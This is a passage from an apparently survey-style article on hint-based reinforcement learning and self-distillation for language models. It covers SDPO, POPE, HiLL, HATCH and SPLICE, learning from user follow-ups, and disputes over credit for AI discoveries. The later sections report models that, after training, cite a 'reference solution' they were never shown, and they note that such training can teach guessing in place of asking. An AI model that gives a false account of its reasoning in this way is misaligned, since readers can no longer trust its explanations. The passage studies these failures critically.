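The team also tried simple imitation, in which the student learns only the tokens the teacher wrote, and only from successful attempts. This reached 96.7% on ToolQA after three rounds, compared with 97.9% for matching the teacher's probabilities on all its attempts. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the hints, and a little from the distillation method.

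### SDPO

Alakuijala's teacher has to write new actions for the student to learn from. In SDPO, short for Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, the teacher only reassesses what the student has already written. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced the method in January. It repeats four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at a question.
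2. Each attempt receives feedback in words, such as an error message.
3. The same model, now with the feedback in its prompt, computes how probable each token of the original attempt is.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with it.

For a question x, feedback f and attempt y, the loss is

loss = Σₜ D( π(· | x, y before t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y before t) ),

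where the sum runs over the tokens t of the attempt. This is reverse KL on the student's own text. Each update treats the second distribution, the self-teacher's, as fixed. Otherwise the model could also reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

In one of the paper's examples, someone asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes range(1, n + 1), and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback, the model no longer wants the "+ 1". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "+" had a probability of 0.6 without the feedback and has 0.1 with it. SDPO gives each token the advantage

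A = ln( probability with feedback / probability without feedback ),

which for the "+" is ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.79. If a closing bracket is the only alternative, its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.9, so its advantage is ln(0.9/0.4), or about +0.81. Training makes the "+" less likely here and the bracket more likely. The word "return" earlier in the program is equally probable with and without the feedback, so its advantage is zero. GRPO would give every token in the attempt the same negative advantage.

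The average advantage at this point, weighted by the student's probabilities, is 0.6 × (−1.79) + 0.4 × 0.81 = −0.75. The KL divergence is +0.75, the same number with the opposite sign, so raising the average advantage is the same as reducing the divergence. Developers can turn existing GRPO software into SDPO by replacing the advantages, and the change adds little computation because the teacher generates no text.

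Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 recent programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after training with an improved version of GRPO, and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. However, the model was trained and scored on the same problems. Half of each problem's tests provided feedback during training, and the full set determined the score. The comparison with GRPO is fair because both methods trained this way, but the 48.8% doesn't measure success on new problems.

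The team did use new questions in separate tests on science and tool use. SDPO averaged 70.2% on these tests and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO did better in biology. The self-teacher in these tests saw a successful attempt at the same question instead of written feedback.

No person gave advice in these experiments. In the programming test, feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and the model's own successful attempts. SDPO reached 39.9% after 60 training steps with only the messages and test results, 42.6% with only the successful attempts, and 48.3% with both. A person's comment could take the place of an error message, but people are less consistent than a Python interpreter, and the experiments don't show how well SDPO would learn from less consistent feedback.

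SDPO also depends on the model understanding the feedback. If a model can't tell which of its steps a comment refers to, the resulting changes in its probabilities are mostly noise. SDPO did worse than GRPO on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its advantage grew with model size. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two methods on mathematics and science questions using Qwen2.5-7B, a model without instruction training. SDPO averaged 38.8% and GRPO 39.6%.

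The self-teacher shares the student's weights, so it changes during training. This lets it improve but can also make training unstable. When Hübotter and colleagues used the current model directly as the teacher, training eventually broke down, and the best score was 36.1%. Keeping the original model as a fixed teacher gave 48.8%, and letting the teacher follow the student slowly gave 49.3% to 50.6%.

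### Where the hint goes

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* compared showing a self-teacher a complete solution with showing it a critique that follows the student's own steps. Two correct solutions usually differ in wording and approach, so a teacher that sees a reference solution would change even the student's correct steps. With a step-by-step critique, it would change mainly the tokens where the reasoning fails. Training on such critiques scored 5.27 points higher than training on reference solutions and 16.11 points higher than GRPO.

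A hint's position may matter more than its content. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) tested self-distillation on financial questions that take several steps to answer. A generic hint at the first faulty step, with no information about the problem, worked as well as a hint that gave the correct next step. Critiques that located the faulty step matched full solutions on accuracy, whereas the other study found a clear advantage for critiques. The model writing the hints didn't need to be stronger than the student, but it had the correct answer when it looked for the mistake.

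If this holds more widely, an adviser who can only say "check this line" may be nearly as useful as one who can fix it. That makes sense when an agent is stuck because it lacks skill, but not when it lacks information. An agent couldn't learn from a generic hint how many seconds count as a quick pit stop.

Commercial developers already use this kind of training. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trained its coding model Composer 2.5 with short hints at the points where the model could have done better, such as a bad tool call. Cursor added this self-distillation to ordinary reinforcement learning.

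### Learning from what users say next

The coaching experiment needed people who set out to teach, but ordinary users also correct models, usually just to get a better answer. For example, a user asks for a yes or a no, the model adds a sentence, and the user complains that they asked for one word. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., March 2026) uses such follow-up messages as the feedback in SDPO. The model gives the extra sentence a lower probability when the complaint is in its prompt, and training makes that sentence less likely in future.

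They trained four models on 14,000 real users' conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The conversations came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. The table gives the models' scores, before and after training, on tests of general chat quality (AlpacaEval), following precise instructions (IFEval), and handling difficult mathematics and programming requests (Arena-Hard).

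| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, after supervised training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gains are small. The largest is Qwen3-4B's on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the answers, but Qwen3-4B also got worse at mathematics and programming. The gains are still notable because the models were learning from comments on other models' answers. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. When trained on unfiltered conversations, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on Arena-Hard.

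A follow-up message often has nothing to do with the previous answer. In one example, a user asks for an email to a colleague and then for the product of two numbers. The second request barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it, and nobody has to sort the messages first. But a user can also push a model towards bad behaviour, and Kleine Buening and colleagues say their method can't by itself tell such pressure from honest correction.

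The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 200 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in more than 95% of comparisons. When the simulated user's taste reversed, the model changed too. The same language model played the user and judged the answers, which probably made the task easier than pleasing a real person.

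Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, the method implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward. They assume that the chance of a user sending a follow-up o is proportional to its usual probability times e^r(x, y, o), where r(x, y, o) is the reward of that exchange to the user. They also assume that a model which sees the follow-up revises its probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The average advantage of a whole answer y is then

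r(x, y) − ln Z(x, y),

where r(x, y) is the average reward and Z(x, y) makes the probabilities of all possible follow-ups add up to 1.

The conclusion is doubtful even if both assumptions hold. In DPO, the corresponding Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers. Here it also depends on the answer, so it doesn't cancel. Suppose one answer gives the user a reward of 10 whatever they say next, and another gives 0. Then ln Z is 10 for the good answer and 0 for the bad one, and both have an advantage of 0. The formula measures how much an answer changes what the user says next, not how much the user likes the answer. The case for the method therefore depends on its test results.

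### Faster updates

Training takes time, so a user who corrects a model today may not benefit until a later version. Cursor has cut this delay to about five hours for its Composer model. The company collects implied feedback from users, updates the weights by reinforcement learning, checks the new version for serious regressions and releases it, sometimes repeating the process several times a day.

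Doc-to-LoRA is much faster because a second network reads each new text and directly outputs the adapter that ordinary distillation would have to learn, without further training. The second network needs extensive training beforehand on many texts with questions about them, but it can then process a new text in less than a second. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, ordinary context distillation took about 40 seconds when it could train on the test question itself, and more than 100 seconds when it had to generate its own questions.

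On a standard reading test, the model with the adapter scored 82.5% of what the same model scored with the text in its prompt. Charakorn and colleagues built the system for facts in documents, and it is less reliable with other kinds of text. When they put the question into the adapter and the document into the prompt, the model sometimes gave the right answer surrounded by irrelevant words. The system may also answer every later question as if it were about the text it has absorbed. That would be a serious fault for advice such as "remove duplicates", which should affect only some tasks.

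### Whose advice is it?

A hint in a prompt helps only the user who wrote it. Once developers train the hint into a shared model, it can help everyone who uses the model, including the adviser's competitors. This matters a great deal when the hint is an original research idea, though little when it is a reminder about duplicates.

In *Mathematicians*, an essay from November, the mathematician Michael Freedman (2026) advises his colleagues to let AI systems teach them everything relevant to a hard problem and to "push them until they are stuck". The person then looks for the missing idea. This reverses the usual arrangement, since the system doesn't have to notice that it is stuck. The approach only works on problems that remain hard for the systems. Freedman writes that if they solve a problem by themselves, it was not hard enough.

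Freedman proposes a shared workspace in which mathematicians agree to let developers use all their inputs as training data. The workspace would also keep a library of people's ideas. A mathematician could describe a workable idea without writing a full paper, and the AI systems would pass it on, with an acknowledgement, to anyone whose work it might help. The systems could also report how useful each person's ideas had been, as evidence for a job or a grant. In return, he writes, mathematicians would have to accept being scooped.

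This plan relies on the library to credit people for their advice. A stored note can include its author's name, but training on the same note changes many weights slightly and leaves no dependable record of who wrote it. If a model later produces the idea from its weights, it may not be able to name the source, and nobody in the conversation may think to check the library.

Some researchers already suspect that companies have benefited from their unpublished ideas without any such agreement. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) and *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (KDnuggets, 2026) report the dispute that followed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster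 says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

Anthropic faced a similar complaint. It announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.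 Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026).

Neither case is good evidence that a model learned a user's idea through training. Buckmaster's main complaint is that people at OpenAI heard about the work, which could have happened without any training on prompts. Two groups working from the same published literature can also reach the same result independently, especially when one of them can run hundreds of agents at once. But outsiders can't rule out training, because they can't see what data a company used or when. Dated records of the training data, and of which employees opened which conversations, would do much to settle such disputes. Freedman's workspace could provide such records for mathematicians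 who join it, but not for a researcher who only wants help with an unpublished draft.

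## Using hints on problems a model never solves

Reinforcement learning can't teach a model to solve a problem until the model has solved it at least once. In versions of GRPO that skip the division by the standard deviation, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125, so the success gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero.

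Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group contains both successes and failures as

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

where p is the model's success rate on the problem and G is the number of attempts. With p = 0.001 and eight attempts, this is about 0.8%. If a hint raises p to 0.2, it is about 83%. Without the hint, the model would need nearly 1,800 attempts to have the same chance of a single success.

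A short hint can greatly raise a model's success rate if it names the right approach. Suppose a model is equally likely to try any of 200 approaches, and the only one that can work succeeds 20% of the time. A hint that names that approach raises the model's success rate from 0.1% (20%/200) to 20%.

Problems a model never solves are common. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, failed all 32 attempts at more than half the problems in a widely used training set. They first looked for ways to get successes without hints. Rewarding the model for less predictable output made its text increasingly random but hardly increased the number of problems it could solve. Adding easy problems to the training made performance on the hard ones worse. After training on 256 hard problems alone, the model succeeded in 13.6% of its attempts at them,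 compared with 2.2% when the training also included 1,000 easy problems. In an effect called ray interference, training tends to improve performance on problems where the model already earns rewards, sometimes at the expense of others.

The hard problems were those the model had failed in all 128 attempts. "Never" is slightly exaggerated, because 0.57% of its attempts succeeded when the team retested it before training. A problem that the model solves 0.1% of the time has an 88% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts.

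### Starting from someone else's first steps

POPE, short for Privileged On-Policy Exploration, gives the model the opening of a human-written solution. A program tries openings of different lengths and keeps the shortest one that leads the model to succeed. If none works, it picks a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then practises each problem equally often with and without the opening, and GRPO rewards correct answers.

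The model gets better at solving problems without the opening, even though it never trains to reproduce it. Qu and colleagues explain this as stitching. Training with the opening teaches the model to finish from a promising position, so without the opening it only has to reach a position like that by itself. Reasoning models also go back over earlier steps, so they practise from positions closer to the start. To test this explanation, the team told the model to continue without repeating or rephrasing the opening. This instruction improved its results with the opening and worsened them without it, as the explanation predicts.

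After POPE, the model solved 42.5% of the hard training problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 32.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of this gain could come from remembering answers, but the model also improved on new competition problems. Training the model to imitate complete human-written solutions cut its accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 48.1% to 33.9%, probably because their style is quite unlike the model's own reasoning.

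### Training a model to write the hints

A fixed opening can't respond to the particular mistake a model is making. Xia and colleagues' method, HiLL, trains a second model to write hints while the first learns to solve problems. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, the hint writer reads the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The solver makes eight new attempts with each. A hint scores well if it leads to a mixture of successes and failures, and if the successful attempts don't depend on it too much. Xia and colleagues measure this dependence, called hint reliance, as

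reliance = ln( probability of the attempt with the hint / probability of the same attempt without it ),

averaged over the successful attempts. In their example, "try factoring the left-hand side" suggests something the solver might have tried anyway. A hint that writes out the factors does the work for it, so the resulting solution would be very unlikely without the hint.

They prove that the success rate without the hint is at least the rate with it times e^(−reliance). For example, if the rate with the hint is 0.4 and the reliance is 1, the rate without it is at least about 0.15. Both rates describe the same model at the same moment, so the proof doesn't show how much training will improve the model. The proof also implies that a hint that raises the success rate by a large factor must have high reliance. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.2, for instance, requires a reliance of at least ln 200,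 or about 5.3. In practice, they divide reliance by the number of tokens in the attempt, which makes the penalty milder, but the guarantee no longer applies.

The penalty does seem to help, though. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.2% on six mathematics tests with it and 42.7% without it. The hints also became shorter and more general. One problem is to find the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines. With the penalty, the hint writer suggested in 18 words that the solver express the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate that parameter, and one of eight attempts succeeded. Without the penalty, it set up the equations in 108 words, and three succeeded.

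Each training step took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long with HiLL as with GRPO. Xia and colleagues gave both methods the same number of steps, so GRPO might have closed some of the gap if given equal computing time.

### Phasing the hints out

In *Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model both writes the hints and solves the problems. Attempts with hints kept strongly influencing training even after the model began solving problems without them. The changes that helped it solve problems with hints were often unrelated to those that helped it solve problems without them. Giving the model more hints per problem made it learn faster at first but do worse later.

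The HATCH method reduces the influence of hinted attempts as the model improves. Among groups whose unhinted attempts all failed or had mixed results, it calculates the share that all failed. It multiplies the advantages of hinted attempts by a weight proportional to the fifth power of that share, capped at 1. Below the cap, halving the share divides the weight by 32. HATCH also trains the model to write better hints, but removes any part of the resulting update that works against solving problems.

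Qwen3-8B averaged 53.8% on nine mathematics tests after training with HATCH, compared with 47.6% after GRPO without hints. It averaged 45.0% when the weight stayed fixed throughout training. Training that keeps relying on hints can therefore leave a model worse off than training without them.

### Hints inside the reasoning

The methods above put the hint in the prompt. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, put it in the reasoning itself and train on the result. A reasoning model with 30 billion parameters works on a problem while a tutor model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares its progress with a human-written solution:

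1. The reasoning model writes a solution, and the tutor checks it.
2. If the solution is wrong, a program deletes everything after the last useful paragraph of the reasoning.
3. The tutor writes a hint about the next missing step and rephrases it in the reasoning model's own style.
4. The reasoning model continues from there as though the hint were its own thought.

Hints have five levels, from naming the next goal to carrying out the step. The level rises when the model makes no progress and falls when it does. At first, the model often ignored hints or stopped reasoning right after reading one. The program therefore prevents the model from ending its reasoning or writing words such as "wait" and "but" for the first 200 tokens after a hint.

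This method, called SPLICE, produced complete solutions for 2,130 of 2,500 competition problems, including 1,362 with hints. The team then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to imitate the edited reasoning, leaving out some damaged examples. The model learned to write the hints as well as the steps that follow them. At difficult points, it writes similar hints to itself before trying something riskier.

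The model trained with repaired failures solved 64.4% of recent AIME problems, compared with 60.6% for a copy trained on the reasoning model's unedited work. A copy trained only on problems that the reasoning model had solved unaided scored 59.9%, which suggests that the repaired failures were useful. On 45 olympiad proof problems, the average score rose from 0.97 to 1.15 out of 7. Nearly perfect proofs remained rare, rising from 20 to 41 in 1,440 attempts.

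### When training has levelled off

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Tell*, started with models that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning. They collected 197 problems that Qwen3-8B still failed in all 64 attempts. The model compares one of its failed attempts with the reference solution and writes a short diagnosis that doesn't give the answer. A program finds places where the diagnosis would most change what the model writes next, picks one, and has the model continue from there. If the new attempt also fails, the process repeats, for up to four rounds.

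At each step of the new attempt, the program rules out any token that the model would give a probability of 2% or less without the diagnosis. For example, with invented numbers, the model might give three tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% with the diagnosis, and 1%, 30% and 50% without it. The program would remove the first token and rescale the other two from 20% and 10% to 67% and 33%. The diagnosis can therefore change the model's preferences among tokens it might have chosen anyway, but can't make it choose one it would almost never consider otherwise.

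With this restriction, the model solved 32.0% of the problems at least once in a single round, compared with 92.9% when it could follow the diagnosis freely. But the unrestricted attempts contained an average of 25 phrases that gave away the hidden information, while the restricted ones contained almost none. Over all four rounds, the model solved 147 of the 197 problems under the restriction. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these solutions and resumed reinforcement learning, which raised its average on three competition tests to 66.8%, compared with 61.9% when reinforcement learning continued without the fine-tuning.

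A simpler method, which showed the model the full reference solution, produced correct attempts at all 197 problems. After training on these attempts, the model scored only 62.0%. The number of problems a model can solve with help is therefore a poor guide to how much it will learn from that help.

The table shows the percentage of correct attempts on tests without hints. All results are compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, except SPLICE's, which are compared with training on unedited reasoning.

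| Method | Model | Tests | Trained without hints | Trained with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 49.6 | 53.1 |
| POPE | Qwen3-4B | HMMT 2025 (a harder competition) | 31.0 | 37.8 |
| HiLL | Llama 3.2 3B | Six mathematics tests | 21.9 | 24.6 |
| HiLL | Qwen2.5-7B | Six mathematics tests | 41.1 | 44.2 |
| HATCH | Qwen3-1.7B | Nine mathematics tests | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| HATCH | Qwen3-8B | Nine mathematics tests | 47.6 | 53.8 |
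| SPLICE | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024–2026 | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 and 2026, HMMT 2026 | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 and 2026, HMMT 2026 | 61.9 | 66.8 |

The gains range from about 3 to 7 points. The methods can't be ranked from this table because the models, training problems and tests differ. Wu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using the same tests, which somewhat inflates all their scores. All these models are small, and it isn't clear how much hints would help the largest ones.

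### Who writes the hints

*A Survey on Hint-Based RLVR* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) lists several sources of hints, including human annotators, stronger models and the model being trained. In most of the experiments above, people contributed only by writing solutions, often years earlier and for human readers, without having seen a model get stuck. Mahdavi and colleagues took their solutions from an online forum for mathematics competitions.

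Stronger models can turn known answers into hints. In *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an expert model reads a coding agent's failed attempt and the correct fix, then writes a hint, usually a single sentence or phrase. The agent tries again with the hint and trains on its successful attempts. An agent based on Qwen2.5-72B then solved 51.2% of new software problems on its first attempt. Training only on its unaided successes gave 44.0%, and another method that used longer plans gave 45.6%.

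A stronger hint writer isn't always much better. In a test of HATCH with Qwen3-8B, hints written in advance by a 30-billion-parameter model led to an average score of 48.8%, compared with 48.1% for hints Qwen3-8B wrote in advance itself. The score rose to 50.2% when Qwen3-8B wrote new hints as it learned, and to 53.8% when it was also trained to write better ones. Keeping hints suited to the learner's current ability seems to matter more than who writes them.

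A model's task is much easier when it can see a reference solution. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the model the problem and its solution, and asks it for three increasingly detailed hints that don't reveal the answer. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, this method scored 42.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, while a method that used hints from an external teacher scored 41.0%.

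In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote hints without a reference solution. After each customer-service task, it read its own attempt and the result, then commented on each step. One of the researchers checked 75 of these hints and found that 17.3% were wrong and 14.7% contained no useful advice, about a third in total. Because the sample was small, the true share of flawed hints could be from about 21% to 43%.

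The hints were still useful for training. Like SDPO, the method shows them to a self-teacher, which reassesses what the model wrote, so it can work even when every attempt fails. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 27.2% to 34.9%, slightly above the 33.2% it reached with GRPO, which used eight times as many attempts. Training the model to imitate the hints' corrections instead raised it to only 29.1%. Imitation makes the model copy any mistake in a hint, whereas with the self-teacher a bad hint affects the assessment of one step.

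Bad hints are hard to filter out by their wording. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found only minimal differences in meaning between the hints that helped small models and those that didn't. Imperfect hints can still help, though. In *H²R* (2026), eight models answered questions that depended on two earlier ones. Imperfect solutions to both earlier questions helped more than the correct answer to either one alone. Correct solutions to both helped the most, because mistakes in the earlier solutions could carry over.

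Hardly any of these experiments involved a person giving advice. They show that a model can learn from a good hint and later succeed without it, and there is no obvious reason the same hint would fail if a person had written it. But they leave open whether people can write such hints reliably and fast enough. HiLL's training covered 128 problems in each of 500 steps. If the solver failed completely on a quarter of them, the hint writer would have produced 64,000 hints. People would have to write far fewer and leave a model to apply them to similar failures, as Alakuijala's team did.

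### When nobody has solved the problem

POPE takes its hints from reference solutions, which exist only for problems that someone has already solved. *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, names this as POPE's main drawback. Reference solutions also usually come with an answer that shows whether an attempt is correct. On an open problem, a program that checks formal proofs can check attempts instead, but it can't supply the ideas for a hint.

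A mathematician may be able to help an AI system that gets stuck on an open problem. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how M. Lackenby used an AI system on Problem 21.10 in the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions about groups. The problem is whether every finite group can be described by generators and finitely many relations so that removing any one relation makes the group infinite. The system tried to prove and disprove this at the same time. One part of the system wrote a proof, and another part found a flaw in the proof. Further work with Lackenby led to a draft, which he extended to complete the proof. *AI co-mathematician* describes this exchange as crucial to solving the problem, and Lackenby thinks the system works best for users who know the field.

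People can also help by pointing out mistakes, which doesn't require them to know the solution. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a researcher gave the model a paper by the mathematician Alexander Schrijver and asked it to improve a lower bound. The model misunderstood the paper and cited the wrong theorems in its first proof. After several more prompts, it found a connection to a quantity called the Bethe permanent and proved a stronger bound, though the researcher calls the improvement marginal. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), Claude supplied the mathematical ideas and the proofs. The human author chose the problems, decided when to give up on them, ran the computations and found many errors.

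These accounts can't show what would have happened without the person's help, and AI systems have also solved open problems without such help. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price, an amateur, typed a problem into ChatGPT without knowing its history and got back what looked like a correct solution. The mathematician Lichtman had tried to prove the same result and got stuck. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) writes that the AI system used there worked without human intervention after it was given the problem, although people later improved its proof.

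People may still have more to offer on some problems. In August, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, they would already have produced far more results, given their speed. He also noted that most of the famous problems they had solved required a counterexample rather than a proof, and he expected his observations to become outdated quickly.

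*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the length, in bits, of the shortest hints from which experts could reconstruct it. Picking one approach out of 200 equally likely ones takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. POPE's search for the shortest useful opening roughly applies this measure, using a model instead of experts. Nobody can measure the shortest hint for an open problem in advance, but a mathematician can offer several suggestions and see whether any leads to a proof that passes the checks.

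The accounts by Lackenby and the others describe conversations, not training, so there is no evidence that the models kept anything from the advice. But once a person and an AI system have solved an open problem, developers could use their proof as a reference solution, giving its opening steps to a later model, as in POPE, and training that model to find the rest. The original problem would already be solved, but the training might help with others that need the same idea.

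## What the model keeps once the advice is removed

A model that does better after training on a hint may have learned any of several things. The agent that listed an institution twice could learn a method, such as checking for repeats when a question asks for distinct names, or a fact, such as where that one paper's authors work. It could also pick up a phrase from the hint, or a habit of acting as though someone had already told it the answer. All of these can raise its score on the training problems, but only the method is likely to help with other questions, and the habit can do harm there.

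### Why a student can't fully match its teacher

Suppose half of a company's clients call a pit stop quick if it takes under 22 seconds, and the other half if it takes under 25. The agent must decide whether a 23-second stop counts as quick, but the request doesn't show which kind of client sent it. The teacher has the client's definition in its prompt, so it is certain that the answer is no for the first kind and yes for the second. The student sees the same request in both cases, so it has to give the same probabilities.

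With forward KL, the student's loss here is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the teacher's answer. If the student says yes with probability 0.8, its loss is 0.32 bits when the teacher says yes and 2.32 bits when the teacher says no, or 1.32 bits on average. The average is lowest when the student splits its probability 50/50, which makes the loss 1 bit whichever answer the teacher gives. More training can't reduce the average below 1 bit, because the student lacks the one bit of information that the hint supplies.

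Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the general result. The best student gives each action the average of the probabilities the teacher would give it under the different possible hints. The loss that remains is the conditional mutual information between the action and the hint:

I(A; C | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, C).

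Here A is the teacher's action, C is the hint, S is what the student can see, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the pit-stop case, the uncertainty about the action is 1 bit without the hint and 0 with it, so training can't remove 1 bit of the loss. If each definition made the teacher only 90% sure, 0.53 bits would remain. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove an equivalent result in *Self-Distilled RLVR*. They split the total loss into a part that training can remove and this part, which it can't. Both proofs are for forward KL. With reverse KL, which SDPO uses, the best student in the 90% case still splits evenly between the two actions, but 0.74 bits remain.

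For a hint like "remove duplicate institutions", the remaining loss should be small, because the student can see the repeated name and the same hint applies each time. For the pit stops, a sensible agent would ask the client, but neither teacher needs to ask, so a student that learns from them learns to guess. This training could even remove any habit of asking the model already had.

### Citing a solution that nobody supplied

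The proofs assume that the student can't tell which hint goes with which problem, but this assumption can fail during training. Each problem usually comes with one reference solution, so the model can lower its loss by memorising which solution belongs to which problem. This doesn't help it on new problems.

Yang and colleagues think this explains why such training often goes well at first and then badly. Early updates mostly teach the student what different solutions have in common. Once the student has learned that, what remains of each update reflects the particular solution in the teacher's prompt. These solution-specific parts cancel out on average, but training applies them a few at a time, and they can build up into links between specific problems and specific solutions.

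Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads both images and text. After training, the model answered a question about whether the mean of a sample of prices was within a dollar of the population mean. Its prompt contained no reference solution, but the model wrote that "the reference solution" used nine values, so it assumed nine prices. Later it wrote that the reference solution's answer was "No", which contradicted its own calculation. Such mentions, which the researchers call leakage, became steadily more common over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked in the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

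The divergence between teacher and student dropped briefly and then levelled off near where it had started, as the theory predicts. It fell steadily when the teacher was a separate model that saw only what the student saw. Leakage was worse when the student learned only the teacher's most likely token at each position than when it learned the full probabilities.

Leakage rose while accuracy fell, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other. Also, the phrase "reference solution" is easy to count, but a model that relied on a guessed answer without mentioning it would be harder to catch.

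### Losing the habit of doubt

A teacher model that knows the answer is likely to express little doubt. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that it usually failed, and varied the amount of help in the prompt. They counted how often the model used ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe".

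| Help in the prompt | Correct | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the drop in doubt words comes from the shorter answers, but the rate of doubt words also fell, from about 14 to 5 per 1,000 tokens.

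The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME changed little, from 54.8% to 51.0%, when it had written those answers without help, but fell to 20.2% when it had written them with the full solution in view. Correct answers can therefore be bad training material if the model could write them only because it had seen the solution.

The two sets of answers also differed in length, at about 12,000 and 2,000 tokens, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a more direct test, which trained four models on their own reasoning with expressions of doubt suppressed. All four did worse on the same competition. The strongest fell from 50% to 30%, and the others each solved two to four fewer of the 30 problems. The models also became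 less likely to correct themselves, which suggests that words like "wait" help by prompting a check.

Kim and colleagues also found that SDPO with full solutions cut the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. In chemistry, SDPO made answers shorter and better. The researchers attribute the difference to the range of problems. If the test problems resemble the training problems, a model can manage without much checking, but unfamiliar problems need it.

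Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that scores fell in all five reasoning models they trained with full solutions. The largest relative drop was 17%, from 37.2% to 30.8% on three competitions, and the smallest was from 61.2% to 60.4%. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a larger teacher that had no solution raised its score to 39.2%. Giving that teacher the solution lowered the smaller model's score to 35.0%, so the solution in the teacher's prompt caused the harm.

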